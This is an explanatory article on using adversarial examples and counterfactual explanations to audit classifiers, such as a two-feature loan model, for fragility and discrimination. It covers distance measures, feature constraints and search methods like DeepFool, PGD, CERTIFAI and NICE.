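# Using adversarial explanations to find fragile and discriminatory machine learning models

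## Adversarial examples, counterfactual explanations and the faults they can reveal

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to a class. For example, it might mark a loan application as "approve" or "refuse", mark an email as "spam" or "not spam", or label a photograph with the name of the animal in it. In machine learning, a developer builds such a model by fitting it to past examples, and usually judges it by its accuracy, the share of new examples that it classifies correctly. But an accurate model can still reverse its decision when someone alters an input in a way no human would notice. It can also treat a minority badly, because accuracy is an average over all the examples.

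Adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations both come from searching for a small change to an input that alters a model's decision. Security researchers look for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the model gets them wrong. A counterfactual explanation helps explain a decision by describing a small change to the input that would have produced a different one. An auditor, meaning anyone who examines a model on behalf of its owner, a regulator or the people it makes decisions about, can use either kind of search to find out how easily someone could fool the model and whether it treats some people worse than others.

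### A loan model with two features

Most classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold. Suppose a lender's model uses only income and debt, both in standardised units, so that 0 is the average among applicants and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The score is

f = 3·income − 4·debt − 1

and the model approves whenever f ≥ 0. Draw income on one axis and debt on the other, and the points where f equals 0 form a straight line, with approvals on one side and refusals on the other. That line is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the decision switches from one class to another.

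An applicant with average income and debt one unit above average stands at (0, 1). Her score is 3·0 − 4·1 − 1 = −5, so the model refuses her. How little would have to change for it to approve her? The shortest way to a straight line runs at right angles to it, and the model's two weights, w = (3, −4), point in exactly that direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the smallest change for any linear score:

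r = −(f(x) / ‖w‖²) · w

Here ‖w‖ is the length of w, which is √(3² + 4²) = 5. So r = (5/25) · (3, −4) = (+0.6, −0.8), which means income goes up by 0.6 and debt goes down by 0.8. The new position, (0.6, 0.2), scores 1.8 − 0.8 − 1 = 0, which is just enough. The length of the change, √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1, is the applicant's boundary distance, the distance from her position to the nearest point at which the decision changes. For a linear model, this distance can be calculated directly as |f(x)| / ‖w‖, which again gives 5/5 = 1.

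Distance here means straight-line (Euclidean) distance. She could also reach the boundary by raising income alone by 1.67 units or cutting debt alone by 1.25 units, but both routes are longer. The formula is exact only because the boundary is straight. A neural network's boundary usually bends, so the auditor has to approximate the nearest point.

### Adversarial examples

Attacks on classifiers predate the term "adversarial examples". Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, trace them to theoretical work in 1988 and attacks on linear spam filters in 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a neural network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it assign each image to a class they had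 chosen. In one set of pictures, the image classifier AlexNet labelled every altered image an ostrich, though the average distortion was only about 0.0065, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 1.

Random noise of that size does very little. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, the model still classified 51% of them correctly, even though they were hardly readable. Perturbations found by the search, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced accuracy to zero. The direction of the change matters far more than its size, which is why an auditor searches for bad inputs instead of sampling inputs at random. Some of the altered images also fooled other networks, including ones trained on entirely separate data, so the weakness was not specific to a single training run.

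Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that tiny changes to many features can have a large effect simply because their effects add up. If each feature can move by at most ε, the most damaging change moves each one by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which shifts the loan model's score by ε·(3 + 4). With ε = 0.01 the shift is 0.07, which hardly matters. If the model had 10,000 features, as an image might have pixels, and the same average weight magnitude of 3.5, the shift would be 0.01 × 3.5 × 10,000 = 350, though no feature would move by more than 0.01.

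They tested the idea on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting each pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction raised the error rate to 99%, although people can read such digits easily. They also tried adversarial training, which is training a model on attacked inputs so that it resists such attacks. For one type of neural network, this cut the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%.

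Researchers still disagree about whether linearity is the cause. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) lists several rival explanations, including the view that networks learn patterns that do predict the right answer but that humans neither see nor use. There is no settled remedy either. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that looked sound until someone tried a stronger attack, and note that adversarial training reduces accuracy.

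### Counterfactual explanations

Research on counterfactual explanations began with the people affected by a decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a lender telling a refused applicant that her income was £30,000 and that with £45,000 she would have got the loan. This gives the applicant information she can use, and the lender doesn't have to describe the model's thousands or millions of weights. Wachter and colleagues wanted such statements to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change next time.

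The idea of a counterfactual explanation comes from philosophy, where David Lewis and others analysed "if A had happened, B would have happened" by asking what is true in the closest possible world in which A happens. Wachter and colleagues kept the idea of closeness, but their counterfactual explanations describe how a model responds to its inputs and make no causal claim about the world. If a lender's model favoured people born under Capricorn, "had you been a Capricorn, you would have got the loan" would be a correct counterfactual explanation, even if star signs had little to do with repayment. This is useful to an auditor because a correct explanation of a bad model shows what is wrong with it.

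European law has since moved some way towards this kind of explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes a judgment about an Austrian customer whom a mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation clear enough to understand and challenge the decision. It added that it could be appropriate to state how far a change in the personal data would have led to a different result, and that handing over the algorithm alone would not be enough.

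### One problem, two literatures

Write x for the original input, x′ for the altered one, d for the distance between them and h for the model's decision. Both literatures then start from the same problem:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x)

The loan calculation solved this problem for one applicant. In one variant, Szegedy and colleagues chose the target class in advance and kept pixel values within the allowed range. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) restricts x′ to feasible inputs, which rules out an applicant with a negative number of credit cards.

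A condition like h(x′) ≠ h(x) is awkward for standard software, because a decision jumps from one class to the other with nothing in between. Wachter and colleagues therefore replace it with a penalty. They pick a target score y′ and minimise

λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where λ sets how much a missed target costs. In the loan model, with a target of 0 and squared Euclidean distance, λ = 1 takes the applicant from −5 to about −0.19, still a refusal. Raising λ to 100 takes her to about −0.002. The method repeats the search with larger and larger λ until the score is close enough.

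Wachter and colleagues described an adversarial perturbation as "a counterfactual by a different name". Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, also call the two formally equivalent, though Freiesleben disputes this. Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2019), in *CERTIFAI*, had already built a tool that used the results of a single search in three ways. The change to an input served as an explanation, the average distance over all inputs measured robustness (the degree to which decisions stay the same under small changes to the input), and the average distance within each group measured fairness.

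Counterfactual explanations can now also supply adversarial examples for training. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) search for counterfactuals while the model is still learning, and train it to resist the partly changed inputs produced along the way, treating them as adversarial examples. Their models became more robust, and their counterfactuals looked more like real data.

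### Fragility and discrimination

An auditor first looks for fragility, where a trivial change alters the decision. For example, an applicant at (0.35, 0) scores 0.05 and gets the loan. Her boundary distance is 0.05/5 = 0.01. If one unit of income is £20,000, she would lose the loan if she earned about £340 a year less, and a typing error could make that difference. One such case proves little, because any model with a decision boundary will have some applicants close to it. It is more worrying when many inputs lie that close, or when the feature that changes the decision should be irrelevant. Freiesleben gives the example of an applicant who obtains a loan by claiming two more pets than she has.

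*A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) finds large differences between models with similar predictive performance in how far their counterfactuals lie from the original inputs and whether they resemble real data. Measuring accuracy will therefore not reveal these differences. Changing only the last stage of a network, which turns its internal representation into a decision, was enough to produce them.

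The second fault is discrimination, in which the change needed to alter a decision, or how easily the decision can be upset, depends on the group a person belongs to. The most important groups to compare are those that differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age for which unequal treatment raises legal or moral concerns. An auditor may also look at a subgroup, a part of the data defined by one or more attributes, such as women over sixty with short credit histories. The subgroup need not have been named in advance.

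Suppose that refused applicants in one group typically score −5 and those in another −10. Their distances from the boundary are 1 and 2, so the second group has to move twice as far to get a loan. If approved applicants in one group typically score 5 and those in the other 0.5, their distances are 1 and 0.1, and a small error in the records will change approval to refusal for far more people in the second group. The loan model can produce both gaps even though it contains neither race nor sex, because income and debt may be distributed differently across groups.

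When a model uses a protected attribute directly, a counterfactual can expose it. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, then looked for changes that would bring each student's prediction to the average. Once they had restricted race to the values the data allowed, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, while those for white students did not change race. This shows that the predictions for the black students depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race was irrelevant, because it shows only one of the ways the decision could have changed. Wachter and colleagues thought that large-scale statistics would uncover systematic bias better than explanations of single decisions would. An audit can combine the two by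 generating counterfactuals for thousands of people and comparing the results.

A small change is of little use to someone who cannot make it. Recourse means the changes a refused person could make to obtain a favourable decision. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) treats recourse as a separate problem, which is to find the easiest action that secures approval, using only actions open to that person. An action may change someone's income but not their age, and may add a doctorate but not remove one. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, an applicant could win approval by reducing her credit cards from five to three.

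When no permitted action would change the model's decision, the person has no recourse. The applicant at (0, 1) has a counterfactual at distance 1, but if she cannot reduce her debt and can raise her income by one unit at most, her best possible score is −2 and the model will still reject her. Ustun and colleagues point out that transparency does not solve this problem, since even a simple model that anyone can read may leave some people with no way to get approved.

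### The order of an audit

An auditor first judges which changes to an input should alter the decision. In a loan application, for example, higher income should help, while an extra pet should make no difference. The auditor then decides which features may change, by how much, and how to measure the distance between the original and altered inputs, and runs the search on a sample of inputs.

The distances show how fragile the model is overall. To compare groups, the auditor separately measures how much effort refused people in each group need to overturn a refusal, and how easily each group's correct decisions can be changed. Averages can still hide a badly treated individual or an unlisted subgroup, so the auditor also looks for those. Testing image and language models requires other kinds of changes to the input, because a single pixel or letter means little by itself.

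Before drawing conclusions, the auditor has to test the search method. A weak search can miss the nearest input that changes the model's decision, which makes the model look more robust than it is. A careless search can return changes that would be impossible for a real person. After discarding faulty results, the auditor has to decide how much the rest prove about the model and the people it judged.

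## Telling a model's error from a reasonable change of decision

A search for the smallest change that alters a decision will succeed on almost any model, including a very good one, because it only needs some input that gets a different decision. A changed decision alone therefore doesn't show that the model made an error. For example, the search can find that a loan applicant would be approved with a higher income, which is reasonable, or with more pets, which is not. Both changes satisfy the condition h(x′) ≠ h(x), so the condition doesn't distinguish them.

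Freiesleben builds much of his discussion on this loan case. An applicant enters her age, salary, capital, number of open loans and number of pets, and the model rejects her application. She would have got the loan with €5,000 more salary a year and one fewer open loan. But the model has also learned from the bank's past customers that people with more pets are more likely to repay. Freiesleben suggests that this may be because pets are expensive, so their owners tend to have money, or because people with pets often have children too and are more reliable. The applicant can therefore get the loan by claiming two pets she doesn't own, and the bank is unlikely to ask for proof.

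Acquiring two goldfish doesn't help anyone repay a loan, even if owning them correlates with repayment and a model that uses the correlation is more accurate on average. An applicant who was a bad risk before is still a bad risk with the goldfish, whether she bought them or made them up. A made-up salary would also fool the bank, but the lie would be to blame, since the model would be right to approve someone who really earned that much.

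### The true label

Freiesleben's main proposal is to compare the model's decision with the true label, the answer that an input ought to get, which usually comes from human experts. His definitions are these:

- An alternative to x is any input x′ with h(x′) ≠ h(x).
- A counterfactual is an alternative at the smallest possible distance from x.
- An adversarial example is an alternative that lies within a distance ε of x and that the model gets wrong, so that h(x′) differs from the true label of x′.

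A counterfactual may or may not be an error, but an adversarial example has to be one, because nobody can attack a system with an input that it handles correctly.

His other example is a postal service that reads handwritten digits by computer and pays the sender €5 whenever a letter goes to the wrong address. In one pair of images, the line at the lower left makes the difference between a 5 and a 6. Human readers rely on the same line, which suggests that the model has learned something sensible. In another pair, the model classifies a 0 with random dots around it as a 5. The digit is still a 0, so anyone who addressed letters with such zeros could collect €5 for each one.

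Freiesleben uses the true label to argue against the view that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are the same thing. A digit classifier that was right about every image that has a right answer would still have counterfactuals, because a search could start from a 3 and find a similar-looking 9. It would have no adversarial examples, because no image could fool it. The argument works only if an adversarial example must fool the model. Browne and Swift's formula requires only a different class, but their description in words does require the model to be wrong, since it refers to altered inputs that make a network "confidently misclassify".

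The definition covers only the altered input, but an auditor should also consider the original. Suppose the model can only approve or refuse, and the change doesn't affect which decision is correct. If the model's decision changes anyway, exactly one of its two decisions is wrong. If the applicant with the imaginary pets would have repaid, the model was wrong to refuse her original application. If she wouldn't have, it was wrong to approve the altered one. The auditor can therefore tell that the model made an error without knowing whether she would have repaid.

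The same search produces mostly errors in images and mostly sensible changes in tables of data. According to Freiesleben, this happens in images because a classifier is trained on a tiny part of all possible pixel combinations and is unreliable on the rest, while real examples of different classes lie far apart. The nearest input with a different answer is therefore probably unfamiliar, and the model is probably wrong about it. In a table of loan applicants, the features depend on one another in simpler ways, and models are more reliable on unfamiliar inputs. The search also tends to change only a few features, often under constraints that keep the result realistic.

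For tabular data, Freiesleben also rejects measuring robustness by the distance to counterfactuals, the method Sharma and colleagues use in CERTIFAI. In the loan case, if the nearest change is a pay rise, a short distance to it is not a weakness in the model. The objection is much weaker if an auditor first separates legitimate changes from errors and then measures only the distance to the errors.

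Other researchers use different criteria. Altmeyer and colleagues knowingly depart from Freiesleben by counting the result of a counterfactual search as an adversarial example whenever the change is small enough. *Generative Example-Based Explanations* (2024) calls for realistic counterfactuals, which resemble real data and differ visibly from the original. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses a similar criterion to distinguish true from false counterfactuals among photographs whose classification changed from "not smiling" to "smiling". *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (2024), which covers altered texts, is closest to Freiesleben. It says a counterfactual should ideally change both a human reader's judgement and the model's, while an adversarial example changes only the model's.

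Human judgement is better than realism for finding a model's errors. If a model changes its loan decision because an applicant has two more pets, a human reader can tell that the new decision is unjustified, since no sensible loan officer would change their mind over pets. By the standard of realism, however, this is a good counterfactual explanation, because an applicant with two more pets is realistic and anyone can see what changed on the form.

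### Nearest, or merely near

Freiesleben also distinguishes counterfactuals from adversarial examples by their distance from the original input. A counterfactual has to be the nearest input that gets a different decision, while an adversarial example only has to lie within the attacker's budget, ε. Attackers may prefer inputs well past the decision boundary because these are more likely to fool other models too. If ε is very small, there may be no adversarial example, but a counterfactual exists as long as some input gets a different decision.

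He regards this as the less important of the two differences, but it matters a lot in an audit for discrimination. In his example, two altered applications both win the loan and are identical except that one also changes the applicant from female to male. Sex has no effect on the model's decision, so the version without that change is nearer to the original. A search that accepts a near-enough result may return the other one, and the explanation will then suggest that being a man would have helped. An auditor who believed it would accuse the model of sex discrimination without evidence. The auditor can check this by changing her sex back to female and running the model again. If she still gets the loan, changing her sex had no effect on that decision.

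### What the changed features mean

Browne and Swift start by asking why, if the two searches are formally equivalent, one produces a sentence that a bank customer can understand and the other an image that baffles researchers. They call this puzzle the explanatory divide. Wachter and colleagues had answered that attacks spread tiny changes over many features instead of altering a few, and that the resulting images don't belong to any possible world.

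Browne and Swift don't accept that sparsity or real-world possibility distinguishes an explanation from an adversarial example. Changing a single pixel is often enough to fool an image classifier, and this is the sparsest possible change, yet it explains nothing. Adversarial images are also possible in the real world, since they keep fooling classifiers after someone prints them and photographs the prints with a poor camera.

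Browne and Swift's own answer is that the changed features mean something to people in one case and not in the other. People know what an income or a grade is, but they learn nothing from hearing that an image counts as a building because of the redness of one pixel. Browne and Swift would like to state counterfactuals in terms of a network's internal units. In an example they admit is contrived, the model would have answered "car" instead of "building" if a unit that responds to hubcaps had been more active. But researchers have found clear meanings for only some of these units. Others are harder to interpret, such as one that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

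Freiesleben objects that meaning cannot define the difference. He points to researchers who asked experts which features were irrelevant to a decision and used their answers to build attacks on tabular data. He also cites others who produced meaningful counterfactuals for images. His pets example supports the same objection, since everyone knows what a pet is and the change still tricks the model.

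He is right about the definition, but Browne and Swift have identified something an auditor needs. Someone has to judge whether the new decision is correct, which is hard with tabular data unless they know what the changed feature stands for. Images are easier to judge because a person can look at the whole picture without interpreting individual pixels.

They also raise a difficulty with relying on true labels. Whether a digit is a 6 doesn't depend on the model's answer, but when a model decides who gets a loan, they hold that "there is no independent ground truth outside the algorithmic decision". This is too strong for the customers a bank approves, since the bank eventually finds out whether they repay. Nobody finds out whether the people it refuses would have repaid, and they are the ones who most often want a counterfactual explanation.

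### Comparing the methods directly

The two concepts may differ while the methods still return much the same changes. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, examined this with algebra and then on data. For a linear score with weights w, let m be the gap between the target score and the current one. The method of Wachter and colleagues, with squared Euclidean distance, then changes the input by

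δ = m·w / (λ + ‖w‖²)

Here λ multiplies the distance rather than the penalty for missing the target, so it is the reciprocal of the λ in the previous section and must shrink where that one had to grow. As λ goes to 0, the change approaches m·w/‖w‖². With a target score of 0, m is −f(x), and this is the DeepFool formula. An attack by Carlini and Wagner uses a penalty that vanishes once the class has changed. It moves the input by c·w, and reaches the same point if c = m/‖w‖². For the refused applicant in the loan model, m is 5 and ‖w‖² is 25, so all three methods lead to the same change of (+0.6, −0.8).

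At any λ above 0, however, Wachter's method stops short of the target. A 2021 preprint by Pawelczyk and colleagues gave an "optimal" value, λ* = ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² − 1), that was supposed to reach the target exactly, but their proof omitted a factor of 1/λ. In the loan model λ* is 25/24, which raises the score by 125/(25 + 25/24) = 4.8 of the 5 points needed, so the applicant still doesn't get her loan. The published version restores the factor, drops λ* and correctly gives the equivalence only as λ goes to 0. It still wrongly describes λ as increasing during the search, when it would have to decrease given where it appears in the formula.

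The algebra holds for models that are linear, or nearly so around the input. For the experiments, Pawelczyk and colleagues used three datasets:

- Adult, with 48,842 people, where the model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.
- COMPAS, with 10,000 defendants, where it predicts whether to release someone on bail.
- German Credit, with 1,000 credit applications, where it predicts whether the applicant qualifies.

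Pawelczyk and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which has a linear score, and a small neural network on each dataset. Wachter's counterfactual method and the DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner attacks all follow the slope of the model's score. The researchers also tested a counterfactual method called C-CHVAE and an attack called NAE, both of which search a generative model, which has learned to produce realistic records. They then used rank correlation to measure how closely a counterfactual method and an attack agreed in ranking the feature changes, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The table gives the range of average correlations on each dataset.

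| Dataset | Both methods follow the slope, or both search a generative model | One of each |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.90–0.98 | 0.63–0.86 |
| COMPAS | 0.88–1.00 | 0.57–0.71 |
| German Credit | 0.92–0.99 | 0.44–0.72 |

A counterfactual method thus agrees closely with an attack that searches in the same way, and much less with one that searches differently. Some of the agreement comes from the experimental set-up. Pawelczyk and colleagues used Euclidean distance throughout and let every feature change, which removed the preference for few changes and the fixed features that often distinguish counterfactual methods. C-CHVAE and NAE also shared a generative model. A rank correlation compares only the order of the changes, so it can be perfect even when one method proposes changes twice as large as the other's.

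A more serious limit is that the experiment never checks the altered inputs against true labels. It counts an altered input as adversarial because an attack produced it, whereas Freiesleben's definition requires the model to misclassify it. The models probably classified some of these inputs correctly. On German Credit they were right about only 71% or 72% of applicants, so some of the refusals were probably mistaken, and an attack that overturns a mistaken refusal with a trivial change produces a correct approval. The experiment shows that the methods propose similar changes, but not how many of those changes lead to errors.

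Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether decision makers who issue counterfactual explanations are tricking their own models. The answer depends on the change the explanation suggests. A bank is not tricking its model when it tells people to pay off a loan, but it is when it tells them about the pets.

### Sorting the changed decisions

Since true labels are missing for refused applicants, an auditor needs a way of sorting changed decisions that can do without them. Freiesleben sketches a basis for one when he suggests treating adversarial examples as small changes to causally irrelevant features that unjustly influence the prediction. A full causal model of who repays is extremely hard to get, and for pixels it may be the wrong tool altogether. But he thinks that partial knowledge will often do, and nobody needs a theory of credit risk to know that goldfish don't pay debts. One workable procedure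 goes like this:

1. Before the search, ask people who know the field to write down which features cannot affect the right answer, which way each of the others should push it, and roughly how large a difference should be able to tip a decision. If they do this afterwards, they may be tempted to find reasons for whatever the model did.
2. Set aside altered inputs that could not exist, such as an applicant with a negative number of credit cards, because they have no right answer. Where someone can establish the true label directly, as with a digit, compare it with the model's answer and stop there.
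3. Undo any part of the change that involves an irrelevant feature, and run the model again. If the decision goes back to what it was, the irrelevant feature tipped it, and the case is erroneous. If the new decision stands, judge what is left of the change.
4. Check the direction. If a higher income alone turns an approval into a refusal, the case is erroneous, because approving her at the lower income and refusing her at the higher one cannot both be right.
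5. What remains is a relevant change in the right direction. Call it legitimate if the experts agree that a difference of this size could reasonably tip such a case, and undecidable if they don't.

The applicant in the loan model who would lose her loan if she earned about £340 a year less is an undecidable case in this sense, because any threshold leaves some people just above it. A verdict of "legitimate" means only that the change was a fair reason for a different answer. The model may still approve too many or too few people at every level of income.

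People have to make these judgements, because neither the model nor the search can, and an auditor who knows only statistics shouldn't make them alone. Any reader can judge a digit, but a loan takes people who know why borrowers default, and a diagnosis takes doctors. At least two of them should judge each case separately. If they can't agree, the case is undecidable, which fits Freiesleben's remark that an input may have no true label when the experts disagree. The lender's staff know the business best, but they have an interest in finding the model's behaviour reasonable, so some of the judges should come from outside.

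However, credit experts can't decide how to treat protected attributes such as age or sex. These may well help to predict repayment, so an expert could honestly list them as relevant, but whether a lender may use them is a legal and ethical question that someone with the authority to answer it has to decide. The auditor should therefore mark the protected attributes before the search starts and separately report any decision that depends on one, however well that attribute predicts repayment.

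## Setting the permitted changes and finding the smallest one

The smallest change that alters a decision depends on how the auditor measures change and on which features may move. In the loan model, the refused applicant at (0, 1) has a score of −5. Her boundary distance of 1 assumed straight-line distance and let both features change. Other assumptions lead to other answers:

| What the auditor minimises | Cheapest change | Size |
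|---|---|---|
| Sum of the absolute changes | debt −1.25 | 5/4 = 1.25 |
| Straight-line distance | income +0.6, debt −0.8 | 5/5 = 1 |
| Largest single change | income +0.714, debt −0.714 | 5/(3 + 4) = 0.714 |
| Any of these, if only income may change | income +1.67 | 5/3 = 1.67 |

Changing debt by one unit moves the score by 4, while changing income by one unit moves it by only 3. If an auditor measures the size of a change by adding up the changes to each feature, the smallest change needed is therefore to debt alone. If the auditor counts only the largest change to any one feature, the smallest change alters debt and income equally, because moving the second feature as far as the first doesn't make the overall change any larger. If one unit of income is £20,000, an applicant who can't reduce her debt needs about £33,000 more income a year.

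The sum of absolute changes suits errors such as a single mistyped figure, which changes only one feature. Wachter and colleagues defend this measure partly because it is a sensible model of independent errors in someone's data. The largest single change suits records in which every figure may be slightly off.

### Distances for real data

Features come in different units, and a distance that ignores this can give absurd results. Wachter and colleagues tried three distances on their law student data. To bring one student's prediction up to the average, squared Euclidean distance on the raw numbers changed the grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at 4, and the exam score from 18.3 to 20.6. Grades vary over a much narrower range than exam scores, so a very large change in grades counted as a small one. Adjusting that distance for each feature's spread gave a grade average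 of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1. Their preferred distance left the grade average unchanged and raised the exam score to 34.9.

That distance adds up the absolute changes after dividing each by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD is the median distance between people's values for a feature and the median of that feature. For incomes of £20,000, £24,000, £25,000, £30,000 and £90,000, the median is £25,000 and the MAD is £5,000. The standard deviation is about £26,000, almost entirely because of the £90,000 income. But if more than half the people share the same value, as they might for capital gains, the MAD is zero and the formula no longer works.

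A change in a category, such as type of job, has no natural size. *counterfactuals* (Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues, 2023) presents a software package that by default uses Gower distance, which handles categories and numbers together. A numerical feature contributes its change divided by the range of that feature in the data, a category contributes 1 if it changes and 0 if it doesn't, and the distance is the average over all features. If incomes run from £10,000 to £110,000, a rise of £15,000 contributes 0.15, while moving from renting to owning a home contributes 1, as much as going from the lowest income to the highest. A search using this distance will therefore avoid changing categories. Adding one millionaire to the data would also widen the income range, so the same pay rise would contribute less to the distance.

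Images need a different distance measure, because shifting a picture sideways by one pixel changes thousands of values and nobody notices. Sharma and colleagues use the structural similarity index, which comes closer to what people regard as similar and equals 1 for identical pictures. They define distance as 1 divided by the index, so the smallest distance is 1, not 0.

### Ruling out impossible changes

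Without limits on each feature, the search can return dangerous changes. Sharma and colleagues trained a neural network to predict diabetes from a dataset of 768 women, then used their tool, CERTIFAI, to look for changes that would move patients out of the high-risk group. For one patient, it lowered the body mass index from 35.3 to 10.1. A woman 1.6 metres tall would have to go from about 90 kg to 26 kg, which she would be unlikely to survive. After they set a range for each feature, the tool instead lowered the patient's glucose from 115 to 71.

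For a second patient, the unconstrained search raised the age from 34 to 44. That is useless as advice, but it can help an auditor find errors. Diabetes becomes more common with age, so a model that rates a woman as lower risk because she is ten years older probably has the effect of age backwards. An auditor studying recourse has to hold age fixed, while one looking for errors should let it vary. The same applies to protected attributes, which a refused person can't change but an auditor may want to test.

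Fixed features, ranges and one-way features such as age are easy to enforce because the search only has to stay within set limits. Categories are harder. Software usually turns a category into several columns, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the rest, and a search that treats these as ordinary numbers will put fractions in them. Wachter and colleagues' data recorded race as 0 or 1, but their first search set it to values such as 0.3 and −0.4. They fixed this by running the search once with race set to 0 and once with it set to 1, then keeping the closer result. This works for one such feature, but ten would take 1,024 runs.

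Features can also depend on one another. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, use records from the lender Lending Club in which the monthly instalment follows from the amount A, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

instalment = A·r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has a monthly instalment of $332.14. If a search reduces the loan to $9,000 without changing the instalment, the record is impossible, because the instalment should be $298.93. Other links are causal, with no known formula. For example, someone who earns a doctorate will also be several years older. Dandl and colleagues note that most counterfactual methods ignore such effects because the causal structure is rarely known.

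An auditor can also require altered inputs to resemble real ones, for example by limiting their Gower distance to the nearest records in the training data. This removes strange combinations of values that no written rule forbids. But it is the wrong requirement for a security test, because a fraudster doesn't need to resemble past customers. It can also increase the change needed to get a different decision for people from small groups, because the training data contains few records similar to theirs.

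### Searching with the model's gradient

The gradient gives the direction in which a score rises fastest and how steeply it rises. In the loan model, the gradient is (3, −4) for every input. In a neural network, it varies with the input, and anyone with access to the weights can calculate it with little computation.

Wachter and colleagues use the gradient to minimise the sum of their penalty and the distance. This search can get stuck at a point that is better than the points around it but not the best overall, so they start from several random points and keep the best result.

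DeepFool, the attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, treats the model as linear around the current point. It takes the step that would reach the boundary of a linear model, then repeats the calculation from the new point until the decision changes. Suppose a model's score is income² − 4 and an applicant has an income of 1. Her score is −3 and the slope is 2, so DeepFool adds 3/2 and arrives at 2.5, where the model approves her. The model would have approved her at 2, so the change is 50% larger than necessary. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest change for neural networks.

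Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed, and looks for a wrong answer within it. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) gives the update as

x ← Π(x + η·sign(∇L))

where L measures how badly the model does on the correct label, ∇L is its gradient, η is the step size, and Π pulls any feature that has gone over budget back to the limit. Suppose the applicant at (0, 1) deserves her loan and the model should have approved her. An attack on a wrong decision has nothing to do, so the auditor aims PGD at approval instead, with a budget of 0.8 and steps of 0.2. Each step adds 0.2 to income and takes 0.2 off debt, which raises the score by 1.4. After four steps the score has gone from −5 to 0.6 and the model approves her. PGD has then shown that a change of 0.8 is enough, though a smaller one might be. With a budget of 0.7 the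 best score is −0.1, so the search fails, and by repeatedly halving the gap between budgets that fail and budgets that succeed, the auditor closes in on 0.714.

Gradient methods don't work directly on decision trees. A tree's score jumps at certain input values and stays flat between them, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. This matters because lenders and fraud departments often use large collections of trees.

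### Searching with predictions alone

CERTIFAI only has to send inputs to the model and read its answers, so it works on trees, neural networks and systems whose owner won't reveal how they work. It uses a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates over many generations:

1. Generate random inputs within the permitted ranges, and keep those that get a different decision from the original.
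2. Give each candidate a fitness of 1/d, where d is its distance from the original, and select the fittest.
3. Mutate some of them by changing a few feature values at random. The probability of mutation is 0.2.
4. Cross some of them by swapping feature values between candidates. The probability of crossover is 0.5.
5. Discard candidates that get the original decision, recalculate the fitness of the others, and go back to step 2 until the set number of generations is over.

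Crossover can improve the candidates quickly. For example, two approved candidates for the loan applicant are (2, 0.2) and (0.7, −1). Both are a straight-line distance of a little over 2 from her position, which gives them a fitness of about 0.47. Swapping their incomes produces (0.7, 0.2) and (2, −1). The model approves the first with a score of 0.3, and its distance from her is only 1.06, close to the true minimum of 1. The second is further away than either parent and will probably drop out at the next selection.

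This search needs a large number of queries. For images of handwritten digits, Sharma and colleagues used 30,000 candidates over 1,000 generations, which could mean some 30 million predictions for a single image. An outside auditor who pays for each query, or can send only a few thousand, couldn't do this. *ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) addresses the problem by building up a statistical estimate of where the boundary lies and querying the most informative points.

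Other methods start from people who already got the other decision. The What-If method returns the most similar record in the data with a different decision. NICE (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2021) starts from the most similar such record that the model also classified correctly, and copies its values into the original record, one feature at a time. At each step it tries every remaining feature and keeps the best swap. In the version that minimises distance, the best swap is the one that moves the score most per unit of distance. NICE stops as soon as the decision changes.

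Suppose the applicant's nearest approved neighbour is at (0.5, −0.5). Copying his income gives (0.5, 1), with a score of −3.5, and copying his debt gives (0, −0.5), with a score of 1. NICE therefore changes only her debt, by 1.5. Measured by the sum of absolute changes, this is less than the neighbour's distance of 2 but more than the true minimum of 1.25. NICE always finds an answer if the data contain a suitable neighbour, because in the worst case it copies all his values. How good the answer is depends on who is in the data. This may be one reason why the size of the gap between groups depended on the search method in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (Cavus and Yardimci, 2026), which compared What-If, NICE and an evolutionary method.

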